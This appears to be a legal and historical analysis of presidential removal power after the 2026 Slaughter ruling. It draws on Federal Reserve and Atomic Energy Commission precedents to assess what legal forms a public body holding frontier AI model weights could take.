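Roberts began his history during the Revolutionary War, when the Continental Congress had printed so much money that the currency was almost worthless. Congress responded by creating the Bank of North America, whose directors answered to private stockholders. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States on similar lines. Alexander Hamilton, who had proposed it, wanted private directors because he thought they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". He also feared that the public would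 lose confidence in a government-run bank. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811 and chartered a Second Bank in 1816. President Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and Congress did not create another central bank until 1913.

Roberts drew from this history the principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference. He argued that Article II must allow this principle because the founders themselves had put it into law. He and Kavanaugh both described the harm that political control of money could do, but that harm alone could not have saved the Federal Reserve's protection. In *Slaughter*, decided the same day, both had rejected the practical benefits of independent agencies as a justification for limits on removal. Kavanaugh wrote in *Cook* that the historical tradition mattered most for constitutional purposes.

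Roberts let the Federal Reserve Board keep both its protection and its existing enforcement powers because of its historical predecessors. Some accounts give a different reason, including DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), which reports that the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that use no executive power. Roberts did not write that, and the claim would have been hard to defend given Thomas's list of the Board's powers.

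The Federal Reserve's descent from the first two national banks is less direct than Roberts suggested. Thomas pointed out that those banks did not officially set monetary policy, hold other banks' reserves or regulate anyone. He also showed that the people who designed the Federal Reserve did not think they were continuing an American tradition. Paul Warburg, its main architect, modeled it on the German Reichsbank and thought the American system was centuries behind. Roberts answered that the early banks had acted as watchdogs over state banks and the wider economy. They may have had that effect, but as businesses dealing with other businesses, with no power to issue rules or fines.

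The early banks were also independent in a different way from the Federal Reserve Board. The president appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors and could remove them. The other twenty were independent because private stockholders chose them. Federal Reserve governors, by contrast, are appointed by the president, who cannot freely dismiss them. The regional Reserve banks, which have private owners, resemble the early banks much more closely than the Board does.

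Roberts replied that constitutional traditions need not stay "trapped in amber", and that the principle matters more than the details. That is a reasonable way to read history, but a court that states the principle broadly enough could find historical precedents for many agencies. He guarded against this in a footnote, saying that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. Congress therefore could not count on the governors keeping their protection from removal if it gave them an unrelated job, such as custody of AI models. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) describes how much executive power a protected Federal Reserve may use as an important open question.

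### Whether another function could qualify

When other officials defend their protection from removal, the Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for precedents from the founding period. An agency would probably have to show that an early Congress kept its function out of the president's control, and that the agency's present powers stay close to that function. Most of the commissions would fail this test, because the federal government of the 1790s did not police unfair competition, settle disputes between unions and employers, or license nuclear reactors.

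An early precedent may not be enough either. In *Slaughter*, Roberts rejected the Sinking Fund Commission as a model because the president controlled its members. The Second Bank is a better precedent by that standard.

Specialized courts have a more promising case, because the Constitution mostly keeps judging away from the president. The Court left their status open in *Slaughter*. It has also let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, keep working while she challenges her dismissal, but said this was not a ruling on the merits. Neither specialized courts nor the Copyright Office is yet a second exception.

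For an agency that would keep dangerous technology, the history instead supports letting the president remove its leaders. The First Congress put the nation's military stores under the War Department, whose secretary the president could dismiss. A lawyer defending a custody body could argue that Hamilton's worry about temptation applies to a powerful AI model at least as well as to a bank, but that argument relies on the harm of political control, which was not enough in *Slaughter*.

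## Nuclear precedents: the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

At the end of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians, took ownership of every American atomic bomb. It is the closest precedent for a custody body, because it held a dangerous technology itself and the president could remove its members only for the same causes as FTC commissioners. But the armed forces had custody of most of the stockpile by 1959 and of all finished weapons by 1967. Presidents made these transfers without dismissing any commissioner, because Congress had given presidents the power to order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

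### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Army had built the first atomic bombs, and a 1945 bill would have let serving officers sit on the board of a new atomic agency and run its daily work. Congress rejected the bill and passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead. Under the act, the president appointed five full-time commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose the chairman. Three commissioners made a quorum. The first commissioners' terms all ended on 1 August 1948, two years after President Truman signed the act, and later commissioners were to serve staggered five-year terms. The act did not limit how many commissioners could belong to one party.

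The AEC owned all the fissionable material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that make a bomb explode). It also owned every plant that could produce the material, apart from small research equipment. Private owners had to give up their title in return for compensation. The AEC could distribute material to researchers, hospitals and licensed companies, but never enough for a weapon. Nobody else, including the Army and other federal agencies, could possess any without its permission. The FBI had to investigate people before the AEC could hire them, and a court could impose the death penalty on someone who passed on atomic secrets intending to injure the United States.

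According to a history of the AEC in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, the idea of putting development, production and control in one agency came from the American plan for an international atomic authority, which Bernard Baruch had presented to the United Nations two months earlier. The history also calls the AEC's power and independence extraordinary.

The AEC did not have that independence from the president. At least once a year, he decided how much fissionable material it would produce and whether it could make weapons. He could also order it to give weapons to the military for any use he thought national defense required. If the military disagreed with the AEC, a liaison committee could appeal to the secretaries of War and the Navy, and either secretary could ask the president for a final ruling.

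Congress also oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The president could not dismiss its members. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its work. The committee could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts, and both chambers had to send it all bills that dealt mainly with atomic energy.

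### Truman's refusal in 1948

Truman transferred the Army's nuclear stockpile to the AEC by executive order in the last weeks of 1946. The main account of what followed is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). Censors removed many numbers and country names before its release, according to The President and the Bomb's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, but the record of who gave each order is largely intact. Because the study is the Pentagon's account of its own successful campaign to take custody from the AEC, its dates and orders are more reliable than its opinion of the AEC.

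On 3 April 1947, the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman aloud how many bombs the country had, because the written report left the number blank. There were about 13. None were assembled, and no trained teams were ready to assemble them. Truman, who had full legal authority over the stockpile but had known very little about it, was shocked.

Military leaders wanted the weapons back. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee, wrote that the armed forces could be ready to use the bombs only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". Lilienthal was not much impressed by this argument and thought only the president could change the arrangement.

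The two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons unit, argued that a single command should control the weapons in an emergency, and that crews could not rely on bombs they had never handled or repaired. He later warned in a memorandum that when "a single function is to be controlled by two masters", confusion may keep someone from acting. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. He also expected civilian scientists to find ways to improve the bombs while inspecting them.

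The liaison committee defined custody as six duties: accounting for the weapons, guarding them, inspecting them, repairing them, and making them available for training and for scientific study. The list did not include deciding whether to use a weapon. Separating custody from that decision suits AI models less well than it suited bombs. A technician can inspect a bomb without setting it off, but testing a model usually means running it, and someone who can run it for a test can also put it to use.

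On 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the atomic stockpile to the military. Truman refused. Three days later he announced that custody of atomic weapons was "the proper function of the civil authorities". In a letter to Forrestal, he cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. According to Forrestal, Truman also said he might reconsider after the fall elections.

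When Lilienthal refused to compromise at a meeting on 18 June, he had six weeks left of his original term under the 1946 act. The removal rule could not have protected him for long, because after that he would need Truman to reappoint him, and he got his way because Truman agreed with him.

### How the armed forces acquired the weapons

Later transfers also depended on the president's orders. The AEC's part varied a good deal.

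| Date | President | Decision | The AEC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1946 | Truman | Army's whole stockpile goes to the AEC | Received the weapons |
| July 1948 | Truman | Stockpile stays with the AEC | Opposed a transfer |
| Summer 1950 | Truman | Non-nuclear parts go to forces overseas | Asked him to approve it |
| April 1951 | Truman | A few nuclear parts go to the Air Force for Guam | Chairman consulted too late |
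| September 1952 | Truman | Military to hold weapons overseas, and those it needs for readiness at home | Kept the rest |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower | More nuclear parts go to ships and to bases under full U.S. control | Agreed |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower | More weapons go to the military, but the AEC keeps the largest | Sent custodians to military bases |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower | Military gets all weapons at its bases and on its ships | Agreed |
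| February 1967 | Johnson | Military gets all remaining finished weapons | Proposed it |

Early atomic bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, without which they could not produce a nuclear explosion. This design let Truman send the non-nuclear parts to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers in 1950, after the Korean War began, while the AEC kept the capsules in the United States, ready to be flown out in an emergency. Proposals to give one group an AI model's encrypted weights and another group the key rely on the same kind of separation.

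At Guam the separation lasted about a year. In the spring of 1951, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked Truman for a small number of capsules. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow found out and called the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request when he saw Dean on 6 April. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the weapons. Dean left with the impression that the AEC would at least have a say in any decision to use them.

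By then, at least one commissioner thought AEC custody was "an empty concept". At one storage site, Baker, the AEC had 11 employees working alongside about 500 military personnel. The military did the inspections and maintenance because the AEC did not have enough staff. A custody body for AI could end up in the same position if it had too few staff to run the data centers and had to borrow engineers from the developer or the armed forces.

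The AEC still had some influence. Late in 1952 the Defense Department planned to ask for the entire stockpile, but dropped the idea after its secretary consulted the secretary of state and the AEC's chairman. In 1955 President Eisenhower decided that the AEC should keep custody of weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even when they were stored on military bases. The AEC posted small teams of custodians at these bases, and nobody could put a capsule into one of these weapons unless a custodian approved and was present.

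Truman had defended AEC custody of the weapons as civilian control, but the custodians had to rely mostly on the military's communication lines to reach their own agency. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in handing the weapons over to the military, and in April 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure for automatic transfer. If any of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency, the custodians had to release every finished weapon without a further order from the president.

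The AEC also replaced its civilian custodians with military officers, first on ships and then, from February 1957, at the bases. The commander of a bomber base or a warship thus became the AEC's agent for keeping weapons out of his own unit's control. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had already argued that the double arrangement served no real purpose, and after this change it is hard to disagree with him.

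In 1959, Eisenhower ordered the transfer to the military of all weapons already at military bases and on ships, including the largest. The military then held about 82 percent of the stockpile. A new agreement in 1960 made the emergency procedure for transferring the rest somewhat stricter. The Joint Chiefs or a higher authority had to order the transfer, and custodians would release the weapons only if the order came with the right code word.

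By 1966 the AEC was due to have custody of only 1,800 finished weapons, about 6 percent of the total. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson gave the order the following February.

Changes in the weapons did much to cause this outcome. The stockpile grew from about 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 12,000 weapons by mid-1959. Newer designs had the nuclear material sealed inside, so the AEC could no longer keep it in a separate building. Warheads sat on missiles that crews had to be able to launch within minutes. A custodian of frontier AI may face similar pressure if the armed forces come to depend on a model for tasks that cannot wait for a commission vote.

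### Why the commissioners' tenure made little difference

The commissioners' protection from removal does not seem to have affected any of these decisions. A president who wanted to move weapons needed only to direct the AEC to deliver them, and the commissioners had a legal duty to comply. If they had refused, he could have dismissed them for neglect of duty.

The AEC's influence came mostly from its technical knowledge, which was greatest in the early years, and from presidents who wanted to hear its view. Some weapons stayed in its custody for almost nineteen years after Forrestal's request, but only because four successive presidents left them there.

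The arrangement still served Congress's purpose. Through the early 1950s, the armed forces could not get a complete weapon for operations unless the president ordered it, which protected civilian control of the military and the president's own authority. It did not protect against a president who wanted to use the weapons himself, since nobody at the AEC could stop him. Congress could leave the delivery clause out of a law on AI custody, but a president would probably claim the same power over any model with military uses.

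### What the Joint Committee achieved

The Joint Committee could not block a transfer either, but it could investigate. In 1954 Congress extended to the Defense Department the duty to keep the committee informed. From 1958, agreements with other countries for military cooperation on atomic energy had to wait sixty days before taking effect, and Congress could veto them.

In late 1960 a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield toured nuclear bases in Europe and learned that allied air forces had planes on alert with complete American nuclear weapons attached. The Defense Department claimed the United States still had custody, because an American was guarding each plane and nobody could take the weapon without "an act of force". Senator Clinton Anderson, who then chaired the full committee, thought this fell short of the exclusive custody Congress had intended. Holifield was more or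 less willing to accept the arrangement while the plane was on the ground, but not once it had taken off. The "act of force" test would be a poor one for AI models, because someone with access to the weights can copy them without force.

The subcommittee's report accused the State and Defense Departments of not complying with the intent of the law. An American commander had put the allied planes on alert in January 1960. The committee believed that the Defense Department should have reported this promptly and broke the law by waiting to be asked. Committee members had to go and look for themselves, which shows the limits of a legal duty to inform.

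The report also recommended that all American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe have permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. President Kennedy's new administration received the report in early 1961, while reviewing defense policy. In the mid-1960s a presidential directive called for the locks on weapons assigned to NATO commands in continental Europe, starting with those on alert. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) concluded that the military had won the battle for custody but soon lost "the war for control", and suggested that the committee's report may have been decisive.

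That is only a guess about cause and effect, but it comes from the side that lost. It suggests that a technical lock can restore some of the control that a civilian agency gives up when it hands over the weapons. But the president controlled the locks, so they constrained him no more than the AEC had. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

### The split of 1974

The AEC both promoted nuclear power and licensed the plants, and by the early 1970s critics argued that it could not judge their safety impartially. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to the new NRC. Weapons production and research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had a single head, and then in 1977 to the Department of Energy.

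Congress therefore kept the commission form for regulating civilian reactors but not for making bombs. For the NRC, it added a limit of three members from one party, which the AEC had lacked, and kept the AEC's grounds for removal. But the chairman serves as chairman "during the pleasure of the President" (statute on govinfo), so a president can change who leads the agency at any time, whatever protection the members have.

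### The 2025 order and the firing of Christopher Hanson

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reorganize its staff. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on license renewals. The NRC charges companies for the time it spends on their applications, and the order enforces the deadlines by limiting the fees it can recover, so a slow review costs the agency money. The order can therefore put pressure on the NRC without anyone telling a commissioner how to vote on a particular reactor.

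Three weeks later, on 13 June, the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without giving a cause. Hanson had four years left in his term. Democrats had held three of the five seats in January, and none of their terms was due to expire before June 2027.

Annie Caputo, a Republican, resigned that summer. That left three members: David Wright, the Republican whom Trump had made chairman, and two of President Biden's appointees, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano. The Senate did not confirm two more until late 2025. Until then, Crowell and Marzano could outvote Wright, and either could have denied the commission a quorum by staying away, but work on Trump's order went ahead.

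They may have feared being fired as Hanson was, but there are other explanations. In 2024 Congress had passed the ADVANCE Act, with support from both parties, to make the NRC faster and cheaper. Crowell had also worked with Wright on a new mission statement about enabling nuclear power. The commission's behavior in these months therefore doesn't show how much the firing mattered, but it does show that a majority appointed by the other side won't necessarily resist.

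The two new members were Ho Nieh and Douglas Weaver. Trump made Nieh chairman on 8 January 2026. In April, after more than a year with an acting general counsel, the NRC named Matt Pociask, a former law clerk to Justice Barrett, to the post (Collins, 2026, *NRC Selects Matt Pociask as General Counsel, Michael Franovich as Research Director*).

At the agency's annual conference in early 2026, Nieh told the industry that the NRC was still an independent regulator but that independence did not mean isolation (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Crowell made the same point. Nieh defined success as "shovels in the ground", meaning construction starting on projects the NRC had licensed. A regulator can reasonably want good projects to go ahead, but one that judges its success by construction has less reason to turn an application down. Critics of the AEC had the same worry about that agency before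 1974.

### Whether reform ended needless delay or weakened safety review

Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, argued for the changes at a 2026 budget hearing (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, 2026). The NRC had just completed its fastest "subsequent" license renewal, which lets a reactor run beyond sixty years. The renewal took nearly half the time and money that had been normal two years earlier. Capito had earlier warned that careless rule changes could create uncertainty, but she found the commission's work so far encouraging.

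At the same hearing, Nieh said the agency had cut about $6 million and 30 full-time positions from licensing, and about $9 million and 40 positions from the oversight of working reactors, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. He also said its proposed budget was nearly $80 million below the previous year's, and he credited these savings to the ADVANCE Act. If he was right, Congress could have had much of the improvement without the executive order, and none of it required firing Hanson.

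Crowell was less confident. He said the NRC was meeting its deadlines while handling applications roughly one at a time, but might struggle when several companies applied at once with different technologies. He also doubted that it had enough people with the right skills for the newest designs. Capito acknowledged that many staff had left. Weaver answered that the agency was changing how it licenses reactors, not simply doing the old work faster with fewer people. He has also argued that fifty years of experience may justify relaxing some of the large safety margins in older designs.

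The reorganization the NRC announced in February 2026 puts licensing and inspection in the same units. According to POWER, developers had long complained that separating the two made reviews harder to keep on schedule. Joint teams should coordinate better, but they lose some of the benefit of having inspectors who did not help approve the plant. A custody body would also have to choose between one efficient team that both tests and guards a model and two teams that can catch each other's mistakes.

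The most detailed criticism is in an 18 September 2026 letter to Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). According to the letter, 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents are under revision because of the order. The letter supports efficient regulation but questions whether the NRC has studied the combined effect of these changes on safety, security and its own independence.

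Existing NRC rules require companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which means below the legal limits where practical. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing this duty with fixed thresholds. Under the proposal, companies could also average workers' doses over several years in some cases, and could sometimes request higher limits on the public's exposure. Fixed thresholds are easier for companies to plan around, but companies would no longer have to reduce doses further when doing so would be cheap.

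Neither side has proved its case. One quick renewal was for a reactor with decades of operating history, so it is weak evidence of how well the NRC will review a new design. The critics have identified risky proposals but no unsafe license or accident that resulted from the changes. Poor reviews may take years to cause visible harm, while shorter waits are apparent at once, so the early evidence will tend to favor the reformers. The letter requested the formal objections that NRC staff had filed against the new rules. Those objections could provide evidence sooner.

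## Legal forms a custody body could still take

None of the main AI proposals in Washington at the end of 2026 would give a public body the kind of custody over frontier models that the Atomic Energy Commission once had over bombs. Most would leave the weights with the developers and let an official or agency inspect, penalize or stop them. Creating a custody body would require a new law, and after *Slaughter* the body's legal form would largely determine who could dismiss its members.

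### What officials and scholars have proposed

The executive branch can already restrict who uses a privately held model. According to FGS Global (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to get government approval before any foreign national used its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. Members of Congress from both parties objected. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, much about the decision was still unknown a week later.

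That month Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI agency, probably in response to the order. An agency that made this kind of decision would be a regulator rather than a custodian, since Anthropic kept the weights throughout. It would also face the removal problem that *Slaughter* created two weeks later.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, outlined a commission in September in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). He suggests five members and a chair, with the power to investigate companies, require reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether the commission should license models. All of these powers apply to companies that hold their own models, so the commission would oversee the companies rather than take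 custody of the models.

The bills in Congress mostly rely on single officials. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The president can dismiss both officials at will. The sponsors may have chosen an existing department partly because the White House had told Congress earlier in the year to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports.

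Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will take over the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

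Several other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without taking it over. In November, three House members from both parties outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority of this kind, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, under which only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

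Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Their bill would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. The president could fire the department's secretary at will, but the pause would reverse the usual effect of vacancies, because a president who wanted development to resume would have to staff the department.

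A separate Sanders bill comes closest to custody. Ma (2026) reports that it would give the federal government half ownership of AI companies, and that President Trump has hinted he likes the idea of government stakes. Ownership could give the government a say over the weights. But unless the law arranged otherwise, officials who answer to the president would probably vote the government's shares, which would strengthen his control.

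The White House has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can shape what people later consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Five days after the accord, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its members include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The companies keep their models under both arrangements. If the administration later took custody of a model, the Force would be an obvious body to manage it, but any member who refused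 the president could lose their position.

### A president's promise not to fire

Sunstein thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can make his commission independent. As a substitute, he suggests that the president might publicly agree to respect for-cause protection. He concedes that nobody could enforce the agreement but thinks it could still be important.

Richard Nixon's administration made a similar promise in 1973, when Elliot Richardson, awaiting Senate confirmation as attorney general, pledged that a special prosecutor would investigate the Watergate scandal independently. Richardson then issued a regulation that barred the prosecutor's removal except for "extraordinary improprieties". In October Nixon ordered Richardson to fire the prosecutor, Archibald Cox, who was seeking tapes of White House conversations. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused,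 and the next official in line dismissed Cox. Strong public outcry led the administration to appoint a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, within two weeks and give him stronger assurances, and he eventually got the tapes.

The promise helped because breaking it did Nixon serious political damage. Cox lost his job anyway, but the harm was reversible because the tapes still existed and another prosecutor could ask for them. At a custody body, by contrast, the president could copy the weights before any political reaction began.

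A written regulation would be somewhat better than a speech. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court treated the rule protecting Jaworski as binding while it remained in force. But the administration that issues such a rule can repeal it, and the Court wrote in *Free Enterprise Fund* that a president cannot bind his successors by giving away their powers. A president could also claim to be keeping his promise while accusing a commissioner of misconduct. A commissioner with only that promise could not ask a court whether the accusation amounted to cause, as Lisa Cook could under the statute that protected her.

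Congress might instead require notice before a removal, but a notice rule is also hard to enforce. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct within an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them without notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but refused to reinstate the inspectors general, reasoning that Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

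A promise would still be worth having because it has little downside, gives senators something specific to hold a president to, and might deter a president who cares about his reputation. It would be weakest against the president a custody body most needs to restrain, one determined to use a model alone. Trump also seems unlikely to make such a promise, since he has defended his dismissals as a constitutional right.

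### Whether holding weights by contract is executive power

After *Slaughter*, Congress can protect a body's members from removal only if the body uses no executive power, apart from the possible exceptions the Court left open. A custodian might try to qualify by accepting models only from developers who agreed by contract to deposit them.

Software companies already do something similar with escrow agents, who store a program's source code and release it to customers if the seller goes out of business. An escrow agent gets its authority from a contract and cannot order anyone to do anything. Roberts's general rule concerned carrying out a law against private parties. He also wrote for the Supreme Court that offices Congress creates do not "necessarily come with executive or even sovereign power attached". A body that stores weights with the owner's consent could argue that it has neither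 kind of power.

The argument is weaker if the custodian is a federal agency, because guarding property for the United States is probably executive work, like the postmaster's job in *Myers*. A court would be unlikely to regard the agency as a storage service if it could also decide whether the armed forces may use a model. No court has ruled on the question. Most likely, a private custodian could hold weights under its own contracts without exercising executive power, but an agency with identical contracts could not.

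Whether developers consent matters as much as the custodian's status. If Congress required every developer to sign, the contract would be a formality and the custodian would be enforcing a law. If Congress instead offered developers something in return for signing, such as protection from some lawsuits, a court could find the arrangement either voluntary or compulsory. A truly voluntary arrangement has a practical weakness, because a developer could decline to deposit its best model or secretly keep a copy.

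Five legal forms would handle this problem differently.

| Form | Who chooses the members | Who can dismiss them | Power to make a developer hand over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission removable at will | President, with Senate consent | President | Yes |
| Body modeled on the Federal Reserve | President, with Senate consent; perhaps regional bodies for some seats | President, probably at will despite the statute | Yes |
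| Advisory body serving Congress | Congressional leaders | Congress | No |
| Chartered private corporation or trust | Mostly private members or trustees | Whoever the charter names, or a court | No |
| International consortium | Member governments | Each government, for its own representative | Only through national laws |

### A commission the president can dismiss

A commission whose members the president can dismiss at will is the safest form in court and has the most power over developers. Congress could let the commission take custody of private models in return for compensation, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear material, and fine anyone who kept a copy. Because the president could dismiss the members, the commission would avoid the objection in *Slaughter*. But he could also remove a majority in a day, and only Senate confirmation of replacements and any fixed quorum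 would slow him down.

Congress could compensate by requiring a federal judge's approval for the most dangerous decisions, since federal judges serve for life and the president cannot dismiss them. Intelligence agencies already need orders from a special federal court for some kinds of surveillance, and Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's order to stop a model. A custody law could similarly forbid copying or releasing weights unless a judge found that the request met the statute's standards.

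No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI. The arrangement would probably have to be narrow, because the Supreme Court has long held that Congress cannot give judges nonjudicial administrative work. Judges could decide whether a release met a legal standard, but they could hardly manage a model's daily use. They would also see only the requests that the commission filed, so a president could bypass the judges by persuading the staff to copy the weights secretly.

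Congress could not reserve for itself a veto over the commission's decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a new law, which the president may veto. The veto that Congress wrote into nuclear cooperation law in 1958 would therefore be unconstitutional today in its original form. Congress could still require the commission to give it sixty days' notice before releasing a model. That notice would allow time to object, pass a law or sue, if the commission complied.

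### A body modeled on the Federal Reserve

If Congress gave a custody body the Federal Reserve's removal clause, courts would probably strike the clause down, because no early Congress kept a function like AI custody out of the president's control. But Congress could copy other parts of the Federal Reserve's design.

Independent funding is the safest of these. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's separate funding, which had continued after the Bureau's director lost removal protection. Sunstein suggests that AI companies might pay for his commission. A similar levy could fund a custody body, preferably one fixed by law so that the companies could not bargain over it. The levy would keep Congress from withholding money from the body, but it would not protect members from dismissal by the president.

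Congress might also follow the example of the regional Reserve Banks, whose presidents vote on interest rates, and let state governments, universities or developers choose some of the people who vote on a model's release.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) limits who can appoint a custody body's members. Congressional leaders had picked four of the six voting members of the first Federal Election Commission, and the Court ruled that anyone with significant authority under federal law must be appointed as the Constitution provides. The president must appoint them with the Senate's consent, except that lower-ranking officers may be appointed by the president alone, a court or a department head. States and universities therefore could not appoint members who hold such authority. Courts have dismissed challenges to the Reserve Bank presidents' votes without deciding whether those votes are constitutional.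 A new custody body would have a weaker defense because it could not rely on a century of practice.

If Congress still wanted to try a removal clause, it could limit the damage from losing in court by providing that the body would lose its power to run, copy or release models if a court struck down the clause. In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on a provision that the rest of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute should stand if one part failed. The opposite instruction should carry similar weight, although the Supreme Court has not decided a removal case involving one.

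The president would then take over the locked-up weights but not a working custody body. The law would also have to provide for the weights, perhaps by returning them to their developers. But such a clause would give any developer that wanted its model back a strong reason to challenge the members' removal protection.

### An advisory body that serves Congress

*Slaughter* still allows an agency that only helps Congress with its own work. Such an agency could answer to congressional leaders, and the president would have no part in removing its heads.

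In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a temporary commission to advise Congress on the government's role, developers' duties, information sharing and agreements with other countries. It would not hold or control any models. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts and representatives of AI developers and the public, and its first report would be due in six months. Baird, a former Commerce Department official, cites the 9/11 Commission, whose recommendations led to major changes in the intelligence agencies.

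A permanent body could probably do more. *Buckley* allowed congressional appointees to investigate and gather information, so experts working for Congress could inspect a developer's security and report what they found. They could perhaps hold a copy of a model to test it, if the developer agreed or Congress obtained it by subpoena. No court has decided whether keeping a working frontier model would count as gathering information. The argument that it does would be stronger if the experts could use the copy only for tests and had to delete it afterwards.

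A custodian controlled by Congress could not lawfully decide who else might use the model. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the comptroller general, who leads Congress's audit office, determine spending cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress could remove the comptroller general, and the Court ruled that Congress could not give the job of executing a law to someone under its control. A congressional custodian whose decisions bound the Defense Department would have the same legal defect.

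Congress also could not hold one of two keys to a government-owned model. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions of the authority running Washington's two main airports. The Court reasoned that members of Congress could not exercise the veto if it was an executive power, and that Congress had to pass a law if it was a legislative one. A congressional key that could keep the executive branch from running a model looks much like that veto.

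A body that serves Congress could therefore warn about misuse but not prevent it. Its warnings would still be useful because the president could not dismiss the people giving them. The body would, however, need the developers or agencies that held the models to give it access.

### A chartered private corporation or trust

Congress could charter a private corporation to hold model weights, or developers could set up a trust without a new law. A charter could let universities, insurers, developers and civic groups each choose some of the directors. With a trust, the trustees would be protected from removal by the president, but a court could still remove one who broke the trust's terms.

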